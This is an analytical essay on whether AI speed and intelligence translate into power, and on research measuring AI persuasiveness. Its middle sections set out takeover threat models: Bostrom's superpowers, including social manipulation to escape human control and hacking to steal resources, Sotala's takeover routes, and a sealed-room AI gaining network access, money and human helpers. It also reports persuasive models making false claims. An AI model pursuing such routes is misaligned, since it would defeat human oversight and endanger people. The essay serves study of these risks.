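If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a hundred years nonstop. OpenAI reports that they wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. That is about 41 tokens a second for each agent, roughly twelve times as fast as a person talks but far short of a thousandfold speed-up. The agents got most of their advantage from working in parallel, so the group was closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to a speed superintelligence, though only in mathematics.

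The result is also a good test of the exponential argument, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If there were only ten plausible choices for each token, 130 billion tokens would be just enough to write out every possible passage of ten tokens, which is about one short sentence. So the agents must have had very good judgement about which ideas were worth trying, rather than searching blindly.

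Some of that judgement came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof relied heavily on work by two Madrid mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had found a way to combine an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one with a singularity. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular outside force. The prize problem required a smooth force, which the agents supplied. Comparing the agents' 88 hours with the 90 years that people had spent on the problem would therefore be misleading.

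Two other researchers, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been using AI models, including OpenAI's, to work on closely related problems. OpenAI started its project after hearing rumours of their progress. It denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If that data did help, the agents deserve somewhat less credit.

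Even so, in less than four days they completed a step that the leading specialists had not. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. The result makes Aaronson's prediction about fast minds working together look much more plausible. It also fits the formula for overall speed-up, because nearly all the work is thinking. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, and a computer can check the answer.

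### Where experiments set the pace

In biology, by contrast, cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies of people can take years or decades. Amodei still guesses that millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is "very skeptical" that they could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

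The formula gives a tenfold speed-up when a tenth of the work is waiting, although Amodei didn't use the formula. He reasoned that most progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, and that ingenuity often limits them more than equipment does. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. In such cases, much of the delay was in the thinking. He also thinks many discoveries are independent of each other, so AI systems could work on them at the same time.

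Clinical trials might speed up too. Amodei argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months. If AI systems designed drugs with larger effects, trials could be shorter, but doctors would still have to give the drugs to patients and observe the results. His tenfold figure is a guess, and the Navier–Stokes proof is weak evidence for it because the proof didn't depend on growing cells.

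A single field can contain both kinds of work. Smidt (2026) points out in *Physics Is Different* that physicists work at very different scales, with different equipment and standards of evidence, and that machine learning has spread unevenly among them as a result. An Einstein who thought a thousand times faster would do better in some parts of physics than in others.

Faster thinking would speed up AI research more than biology but less than mathematics. AI researchers can test many of their ideas on a computer, without waiting for cells to grow. But they need scarce chips for their experiments, and training a large model can take months, so faster thinking would speed up only part of the work. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every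 field by 2030, partly because AI has improved so fast in fields where a computer can check the answers.

Even in mathematics, it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a real breakthrough, as Patel discussed in an interview with the maths educator Grant Sanderson. A computer can check a proof in hours, but the value of a concept depends on what later mathematicians do with it. Fast AI mathematicians could shorten that wait by doing the later work themselves, but an AI biologist testing a new drug for ageing would still have to wait for its patients to grow old.

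## Could a highly capable mind be powerless?

Slow experiments would only delay a brilliant mind, but one with no money, no machines to control and nobody willing to help might achieve nothing. Whether it would still count as superintelligent depends on the definition.

### Success and ability

If intelligence means success in reaching goals across many domains, a powerless superintelligence is a contradiction, because a mind that can't bring about any outcomes doesn't reach its goals. If intelligence means the ability to solve problems, a mind could be both superintelligent and powerless. A mathematician who goes to prison loses much of her power to act but is still as good at mathematics.

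Legg and Hutter's definition mentions goals but still allows for a powerless superintelligence. Their formula scores every agent across the same environments, not by what it achieves from its own starting position. A prison cell is just one of a vast number of environments, and every agent would do badly in it, so a brilliant prisoner could still get an excellent score.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticizes Bostrom's book for using three different notions of intelligence: the ability to perform most of the cognitive tasks that people can perform, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could be highly intelligent in any of these senses and still have no influence on the world. So Bostrom can't treat a superintelligence as powerful by definition, and has to argue that it would find a way to acquire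 power.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their picture of the future on the difference between capability and power. They use these terms in place of intelligence and superintelligence, which they call "slippery concepts" in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). They expect people and organisations to stay in control of advanced AI, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. Separating capability from power makes this future conceivable, but people could also choose to give capable systems a lot of power.

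### Stalin and the physicists

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), an essay from May, starts with a conversation in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had really defined power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

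Legg and Hutter could avoid this conclusion, because their definition would also require Stalin to do well as a castaway, a chess player and a clerk with no party behind him. But Patel's main point is that if intelligence means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes, and he suspects that extreme power is more closely related to height than to this skill.

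In Patel's view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and it gives its president much authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us, because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out most of what matters in politics.

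One of his readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can matter a lot for gaining power even if the cleverest people rarely hold it. Suppose that power and intelligence both followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.4. Someone whose power was five standard deviations above average would typically have an IQ of 130, only two standard deviations above average. In a country of 300 million, nearly 7 million people would have a higher IQ.

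People also differ from one another much less than they differ from other animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has remarked that not many chief executives are chimpanzees. He adds that social skills are in the brain too, so a mind that was superhuman only at physics and chess would lack part of what he means by intelligence. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he claims that training AI on tasks such as coding does little to produce them.

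Patel also argues that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who wrote that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. The proposed reason is that people in smarter societies save more and cooperate better, which helps everyone around them. But the comparison between countries is hard to interpret, because rich countries can afford better schools and food, which can both raise test scores.

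Patel's historical example, which doesn't depend on those scores, is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. But Britain had many people like him, and together they helped it build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, which he thinks is more likely than a single AI outwitting the world.

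### A thousand copies

Another of Patel's readers pointed out that a single AI may already be a group. It can copy itself and pass its memories to the copies, and AI systems can communicate with each other more easily than with us. This reader agreed that groups would win but didn't find that reassuring.

A longer reply to Patel on the EA Forum explains why copies might be especially powerful. Among humans, one person understands physics and another knows how to lead. The physicist's knowledge has little effect until someone organises people to use it, so power goes to whoever is good at directing others. An AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals without having to persuade each other.

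This deals with trust inside the group, but the group still has to get what it needs from outsiders. A thousand copies in one data centre depend on electricity and chips that somebody else owns. They can't vote or legally own property, and the owner can switch them off. Stalin controlled an army and a police force even though his subordinates were not copies of him. The copies would have to earn or steal similar power, or persuade people to give it to them.

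In November, Patel forecast superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have put it much later. He moved the date because his view of how quickly AI is improving had changed, so he can revise the forecast without changing his account of power. Two weeks later, introducing the debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he described future AIs that "swamp humans in population size and cognitive power", which fits his emphasis on groups.

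One part of the May argument is now less secure, though. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit Patel's videos. Patel nevertheless expects AI systems to get so good at AI research that they soon produce successors "better than humans at everything", which would presumably include winning people's trust. It would then matter little that training on code doesn't teach politics, although such a system would still start without any office or legal authority.

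Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, is more worried. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month, he says the risk that AI will take over or disempower humanity within the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%. He thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people very little chance of competing with it. No system has yet shown such abilities, but his forecast contradicts the idea that a superintelligence would be weak because it lacked experience of the outside world.

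### Chimpanzees, cats and emus

Bostrom's case that intelligence leads to power starts from human history. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an instalment of the online reading group on his book, he argues that our mental faculties are only slightly better than those of other species, but made us dominant by letting us pass on culture. Much greater intelligence might therefore bring extreme power.

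Ernest Davis objected that much larger increases in brain size occurred before humans evolved and had no such effect. An elephant's brain is thousands of times heavier than a mouse's, but elephants don't control the lives of mice. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse.

In *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman argues that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. The technologies that gave us great power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, which Chapman credits to culture. He also thinks the huge gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly had nothing to do with people being born more intelligent.

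Chapman overstates how weak early humans were. With stone tools, clothing and fire, they had spread across most of the world before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees never left Africa. Chimpanzees also had just as long to invent writing. But he is right that the same kind of brain can have very different amounts of power at different times, and that intelligence alone doesn't explain the difference.

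This isn't obviously reassuring. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that if passing on culture made humans powerful, a better way of passing it on could be powerful too. A person needs about twenty years to learn a fraction of what others know, while an AI has absorbed much of the world's writing before anyone uses it, and a new copy starts with everything the original learned in training. But culture also includes hospitals, factories and courts, which an AI doesn't acquire by reading.

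The programmer Maciej Cegłowski (2016) gave some humorous counterexamples in his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. Stephen Hawking could study feline psychology for the rest of his life and still fail to talk his cat into a carrier. Cegłowski thought it was fair to choose a man who couldn't move, since an AI on a server would also have to rely on talking. Einstein could try to push a cat into the carrier, but he would then be relying on force, and the cat could fight back. In another of his examples, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill emus that were damaging crops in the 1930s, but the emus scattered and the soldiers gave up.

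Over a longer period, people have had more power over emus and cats than these examples suggest. Farmers later killed tens of thousands of emus for government bounties, and people decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed. Hawking could also have asked an assistant to put the cat in the carrier, in which case his ability to get help from another person would have moved the cat, not his intelligence. That supports Patel's account of power better than the idea that a brilliant mind must be helpless.

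Cegłowski's more serious point is that a vastly superior mind might not understand us, just as we can't think like a cat. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including letters, novels and arguments, and we have nothing comparable from cats. So there is less reason to expect the models to fail to understand us.

He also described a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who spent his days lying around and playing video games. A capable mind achieves nothing without some drive to use its abilities. This is probably the easiest condition for an AI to meet, because developers train agents to keep working until they finish a task, and few customers would pay for one that was unwilling to work.

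### Bostrom's six superpowers

High intelligence in one narrow sense might bring no power. Bostrom mentions the possibility of a system that answers IQ questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else". He therefore asks which abilities would help an AI take control of the world, and lists six "cognitive superpowers". The table's first two columns follow the summary in *Superintelligence 8*. The third adds what a system would need from outside itself to use each superpower.

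| Superpower | What it is for | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | Computing power |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Some way to carry out its plans |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control | People who pay attention |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure | A connection to other machines |
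| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | Laboratories, materials and time |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover | Customers and somewhere to keep the money |

Bostrom reserves the word "superpower" for an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI would have the social manipulation superpower only if it could outdo all the world's advertisers, diplomats and party leaders together, including any who were using AI themselves. Selling more cars than the best human salesman would not be enough.

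Bostrom also thinks that a system with some of these abilities could acquire others. An AI that was brilliant at AI research could give itself better social skills. Commenters in the reading group suggested that an AI highly skilled at manipulation could recruit human researchers to improve it, and that one highly skilled at hacking or business could get the money to hire them.

These routes make sense, but the steps take time and depend on things outside the machine. An AI can redesign a program entirely on a computer, but it would have to test new social skills on people, who reply at human speed. If abilities are as separate as in Epoch's contingent world, each would also need its own training. An ability well below Bostrom's standard might not be enough to start the process, since many human hackers have stolen money and none has used it to gain superhuman abilities in other areas.

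### Sotala's crucial capabilities

An AI may not need to pass Bostrom's test to be dangerous. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala (2018) asks us to imagine a system that has only the abilities it needs to take over the world. It might be bad at poetry and only average at physics. Sotala calls the abilities needed for a takeover "crucial capabilities", and focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

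Sotala argues that an AI only has to be far ahead in the dimensions that matter, in reply to critics who say that intelligence has too many dimensions for superintelligence to be a threat. How far ahead depends on its opponents. For example, a new disease is less dangerous to a world that can quickly make vaccines. Sometimes no special ability is necessary, since anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

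Sotala also uses a lower threshold for disaster. Bostrom was concerned with a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough to dominate the world completely. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019), the full version of the argument, adds a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala counts an event as catastrophic if it seriously damages human well-being around the world and kills at least ten million people.

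"Disjunctive" means that any one of several routes would be enough. Suppose a route to takeover requires four steps, each with a 70% chance of success. The route as a whole then has a 24% chance. With six independent routes like this, the chance that at least one succeeds is 81%. But the routes may not be independent. If they all require an internet connection that the machine doesn't have, they will all fail, however many there are.

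People might supply the missing connection themselves. Sotala lists reasons developers might release an AI voluntarily, including profit, pressure from competitors, criminal aims, moral conviction and trust in the system's safety. A dying person might also release one in the hope of a cure. He describes an AI that officially only advises a company but has never been wrong. No manager wants to risk their job by ignoring it, so in practice the AI makes the decisions.

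### A machine in a sealed room

A machine that solves every kind of problem far better than any human would still be powerless if it ran on a computer in a sealed room, with no network connection, no money and nobody to read its output. It might design a cheap cure for malaria, but nobody would ever make the drug, and making the machine twice as intelligent would not help.

Once the computer is connected to the internet, it can steal money and copy itself onto other computers if it is good enough at hacking, so it may soon have everything else it lacks. If it isn't good enough, it can still read and post messages, but it will run into the spam filters, passwords and limits on repeated requests that companies set up to stop human attackers.

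If the AI has money, it can rent more computers and pay people for small jobs, and those people only have to believe that they will get paid. But money is useful only while other people accept it, and a bank can freeze an account. The reading group discussed an AI that wins a large share of the world's wealth by trading shares. One commenter thought that governments would close the stock markets, or make traders turn up in person, before letting a machine become so dominant.

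Finally, the machine could have listeners, people who read its output and might act on it. They can build things, sign contracts and vouch for the machine to others. They can also refuse, even if they can't find a flaw in its argument. Cegłowski imagined visitors in strange robes who make a watertight case that a UFO is coming. He thought you should still not join them, because everything else about them suggests a cult. A machine would therefore need a good reputation or a trusted sponsor as well as good arguments.

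The order of these additions matters. A bank account is useless to a machine that can't contact the bank, but a single listener could open the account, plug in the network cable and tell other people about the malaria drug.

On Bostrom's view, the most important addition is the first one that lets the machine use a superpower, because it could then get the rest for itself. For Sotala, it depends on the machine's crucial capability, since hacking requires the network and manipulation requires listeners. Patel's argument implies that listeners matter most, particularly any who can give the machine a recognised position, such as control of a company's budget. Cegłowski would probably agree that everything depends on the listeners, but he would expect many of them to resist, like the cat. Chapman's history suggests that the network matters most, because it gives access to tools and knowledge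 that other people have built up. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the main question would be whether people could take each of these things away.

Listeners seem the most important because they can provide everything else, even to a machine with no talent for hacking or business. They may not need much persuading. The owners of the trading programs in the crash of May 2010 connected them to the market because they expected to make money, without any persuasion from the programs. A machine would need exceptional persuasive ability mainly to get things that people had decided not to give it.

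## Can persuasive ability be measured apart from general capability?

A machine might become exceptionally persuasive while remaining unexceptional at most other things. In an October 2023 post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reported this as a warning, since Altman had added that it could lead to some very strange outcomes.

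If Altman was right, tests of maths and coding would give little warning of a very persuasive machine. Whether he was right depends on the last of four questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can we define persuasive ability without mentioning general capability?
- Can we score it with a test of its own?
- Can developers train it without making a model better at other things?
- Do models in fact acquire it separately, earlier or later than their other abilities?

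Two traits can be separable in some ways but not in others. Height and weight, for example, have separate definitions, and we measure them with different instruments. A diet can change a child's weight without affecting height. But children gain both as they grow, so taller children are usually heavier.

### Defining persuasion

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication. Someone can be good at this without much general capability. For example, a baby can get its parents out of bed at night by crying.

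Persuasive ability overlaps with general capability because persuading people is a cognitive task. It counts towards general capability just as a history mark counts towards a pupil's average, but we can still measure it separately.

This overlap makes Altman's forecast less bold than it seems. If "superhuman at general intelligence" means beating people in virtually every domain, including social skills, a machine can't meet that definition until it is superhuman at persuasion, unless persuasion is one of the few exceptions. So superhuman persuasion would almost have to come before superhuman general intelligence, as superhuman chess did in the 1990s, and Altman's only real prediction is that it would come "well before".

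Economists have a more exact definition of persuasion, which *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) applies to AI. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender decides what evidence a receiver will see. The receiver knows how the sender made this choice, updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and then acts.

The standard example is a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. With no evidence, she convicts nobody. If the prosecutor orders a perfect test, the judge convicts only the 30 who are guilty. But the prosecutor could instead order a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows how the test works and reasons correctly.

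The persuader's gain is how much the evidence can raise his expected payoff, in this case from no convictions to 60. The definition doesn't include the prosecutor's intelligence. Even a superintelligent prosecutor could not get more than 60 convictions from this judge, because 30 guilty people can't make up half of a larger group. Real listeners make mistakes and rarely know how a speaker chose his evidence, so the limit on persuading them may be higher, but it still depends partly on the listener.

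### Scoring persuasion

Researchers usually measure persuasion by attitude shift. They ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, let some of them talk to a persuader, and then ask everyone again. If the people who had the conversation average 60 afterward and the control group averages 52, the effect is 8 points. The control group is necessary because people also change their answers for other reasons, such as having had more time to think.

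An average shift of 8 points on a 100-point agreement scale could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest didn't move. Some participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, and others may change their minds back the next day. Results from different studies can also be hard to compare, because some researchers report the average shift and others report how many people changed sides. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, the average shift is 10 points, but the share who agree rises from 0% to 100%.

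An easier method is to ask people, or another AI model, to rate how persuasive a written argument is. This measures opinions about persuasion, and a reader can call an argument persuasive without changing her mind. Ratings by models also matched human judgements poorly in a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues, which Cheng and You cite.

*An Autonomous Debating System* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes IBM's Project Debater. In a public debate in 2019, the system argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a champion human debater. Audience support for the machine's side fell from 79% before the debate to 62% afterwards, so Natarajan won. But when the organisers asked which speaker had done more to enrich the audience's knowledge, 58% chose the machine and 20% chose Natarajan. The same audience therefore favoured different speakers on persuasion and informativeness,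 though this was only one debate and the machine had less room to gain supporters.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models argue for opposing answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. They measured a debater's persuasiveness by how often it won. Human judges who followed a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had no help. Making the debaters better at winning also made the judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

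Winning such a debate is different from changing a voter's mind about immigration, because the judge in the experiment had no prior opinion to defend and heard from an opponent who could point out errors. A voter talking to a chatbot usually already has an opinion and hears only one side.

Finally, researchers can measure behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured donations of real money as well as attitudes. Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI without such instructions, or no AI, then measured their attitudes again and gave them a chance to act. Its researchers also distinguished efficacy, how well manipulation works, from propensity, how readily a model attempts it. A model that could persuade people well would still have no effect in an experiment if it refused to try.

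Behaviour is the hardest outcome to fake, but experiments usually measure small actions taken soon after the conversation, and a person persuaded to give away a few dollars might still not change her vote.

### Scale, training and prompts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion up to that time. In three studies, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers instructed each model to argue for the position, then measured how far participants' views shifted on a 0–100 scale compared with a control group. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

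A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more, so a test that uses only written arguments would underestimate how persuasive these models are. About 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later, so a test that stops when the conversation ends would overstate the lasting effect.

The researchers then compared the main things that developers and users can change. The table gives the number of points that each change added.

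| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times the scale, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the scale, models with identical chat training | 1.83 |
| Ten times the scale, models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 (not reliable) |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, apparently of the same scale | 3.50 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, leading companies' models | 0.63 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 (not reliable) |
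| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

Scale mattered when the researchers kept post-training the same. They trained open models of very different sizes on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, and each tenfold increase in scale added 1.83 points.

The trend was much weaker among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The estimate was 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so scale might have made no difference or might have mattered as much as in the open models. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant.

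The clearest case is GPT-4o. OpenAI released one version in August 2024 and another in March 2025, apparently with the same scale but different post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. Based on the overall trend for scale, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to get the same gain. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

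Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, with 8 billion parameters, that can run on a good laptop. The reward model raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that even people with limited computing resources might be able to build highly persuasive AI.

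That conclusion needs some care because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o. The small model wrote the replies, but a much larger one chose between them, so we can't attribute all the persuasive skill to the small model. The experiment shows that persuasion can improve without using a larger model to write the replies, but it leaves open how well a small system could do entirely by itself.

Training a model on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations was a purer test, because any skill gained would be in the model itself. It added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. But *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports a better result from the same general method. A model trained on persuasive material changed attitudes 73% more than a "conspiracy-only" comparison model, although the size of the effect depended on participants' prior beliefs.

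Cheng and You trained an even smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, by rewarding it whenever it moved a listener towards its position. They report that it became about as persuasive as large models. But the listeners were also language models. Forty-five people checked transcripts and generally found that the simulated listeners changed their views in reasonable ways, but nobody tested whether the small model could persuade those people. A model that practises on simulated listeners might learn tactics that work only on them.

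Developers can train persuasive ability separately from general capability to some extent. Nobody has yet shown that a small model, working alone, can persuade human listeners as well as the best systems can.

### Facts, true and false

Personalisation made AI models only slightly more persuasive in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, although many people had expected it to be the main source of AI's persuasive power. They gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. These methods increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and none added more than one point.

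The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction.

Strategies also tended to work better when they produced more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a measure called claim density. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, and claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the experimental conditions. This is only a correlation, and a model that produces more claims may differ in other ways too.

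The more persuasive models made more claims, but many of the additional ones were false. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version of GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. By contrast, when Khan and colleagues made their debaters better at winning, the judges chose the right answer more often.

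The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The more likely explanation seems to be that a model makes more mistakes when it produces many claims quickly.

The researchers also estimated that combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation would produce an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Such a system would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. A developer who tested only factual accuracy might therefore rate the most persuasive system as one of the worst.

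### Scale is not general capability

Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with scale, so their results don't show that persuasion is largely independent of general capability. A model can become much more capable without any increase in scale. In Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, for example, o3 scored far above GPT-4o on a capability index although it was hardly better at predicting text.

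The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o has the same weakness. OpenAI's new post-training might have made the model better at many tasks, including persuasion. The fall in accuracy suggests that the model did not improve at everything, but we can't tell from it how the model's reasoning or ability to follow instructions changed.

The prompts are better evidence because they don't change a model's network or what it learned in training, so its general capability stays the same. A few sentences of instruction still added 2.29 points, more than the predicted effect of a tenfold increase in scale. This shows that a model's persuasiveness in a given conversation can fall well short of what it is capable of. It doesn't show that the underlying ability is separate from general capability, because a more capable model might get more out of the same instructions.

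To settle the question, researchers would need to test many models for persuasion, measure their general capability with benchmarks that don't involve persuasion, and see how closely the two correlate. They would also have to control for release date, since newer models tend to be better at nearly everything.

### Claude, GPT and Grok

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) began such a comparison by testing seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models argued about raising the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

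In the first experiment, in August 2025, every model persuaded more people than a campaign advertisement did. On immigration, the models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. The difference may be due as much to the conversational format as to AI, because the video lasted a minute at most and viewers could not argue with it.

The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models from three of the companies and tested Grok 4 again. The chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to its side. In the plain condition, the researchers just told the model to persuade. In the information condition, they gave it the fact-based instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues.

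| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude came first overall and Grok last. The August results were similar, although Grok narrowly beat GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage. The overall averages are uncertain because effects varied a lot between issues and between arguing for a policy and against it. The ranking is more certain for the minimum wage alone, where Claude led Grok by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 4.

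Grok's low position is surprising if persuasion follows general capability. Chen and colleagues note that Grok 4 got 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. But Grok's developer, xAI, got that score with Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel, and one exam is a poor measure of general capability. Even so, Grok 4 was certainly one of the leading models of its time, and it was well behind its rivals in persuading people.

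The ranking changed with the prompt. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The gap between its two scores was larger than the gap between Claude's and Grok's overall scores. GPT-5's drop is unlikely to be a fluke, because GPT-4.1's score also fell with the information prompt in August, from 17.1 to 12.7.

How persuasive a model appears can depend on the prompt, which is a problem for any claim about how persuasive it "really" is. The usual solution is to try several prompts and report the best result, since a person who wants to misuse the model can do the same. Measured by their best results, GPT-5 and Claude were about equally persuasive in November.

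A study by Chen and colleagues also counts against claim density as a general explanation. They had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for the use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people changed their minds. Urging people to act, for example by calling their state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt. But a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person already seems convinced, so the association doesn't prove that the suggestion persuaded anyone.

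### Do general gains make models more persuasive?

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase" in political persuasiveness. Their main evidence is that the new models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, while an older model, Claude 3.5, was no more persuasive than humans in their similar earlier experiment.

Grok 4 was in both new experiments, so it can also serve as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.2 points ahead of Grok in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 6.0 points ahead in November. OpenAI's model went from 1.0 point behind Grok to 3.8 points ahead, and Google's went from 1.4 points ahead to 2.9. All three companies' models also improved relative to Grok on immigration.

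This is weak evidence that newer models are more persuasive. Each gain is small enough to be due to chance. The two experiments also differed in more than which models they used. In August, the chatbots argued for one side of each issue and talked to people regardless of their opinions.

Even a clear improvement from one model to the next wouldn't show what caused it, because companies change several things at once. "Drive" is too strong a word for what Chen and colleagues found, because they didn't manipulate general capability or test whether it predicted persuasion across their models. Seven models would have been too few for that test, since even a correlation of 0.7 would not be statistically significant.

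Other evidence suggests that persuasive ability is linked to general capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which models talked to people about nine controversial topics. General capability had a strong positive correlation with persuasive success, and advanced reasoning models did best. Weaker persuaders often caused a "backfire effect", leaving people more convinced of their original view. Cheng and You also found that stronger models were more persuasive, though their listeners were simulated.

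These results are compatible with those of Hackenburg and colleagues if general capability matters most among the weakest models. A very small model may contradict itself or forget what the listener just said, and it will become more persuasive as it gets better at conversation in general. The leading models no longer have these problems, so differences in training and instructions may matter more among them.

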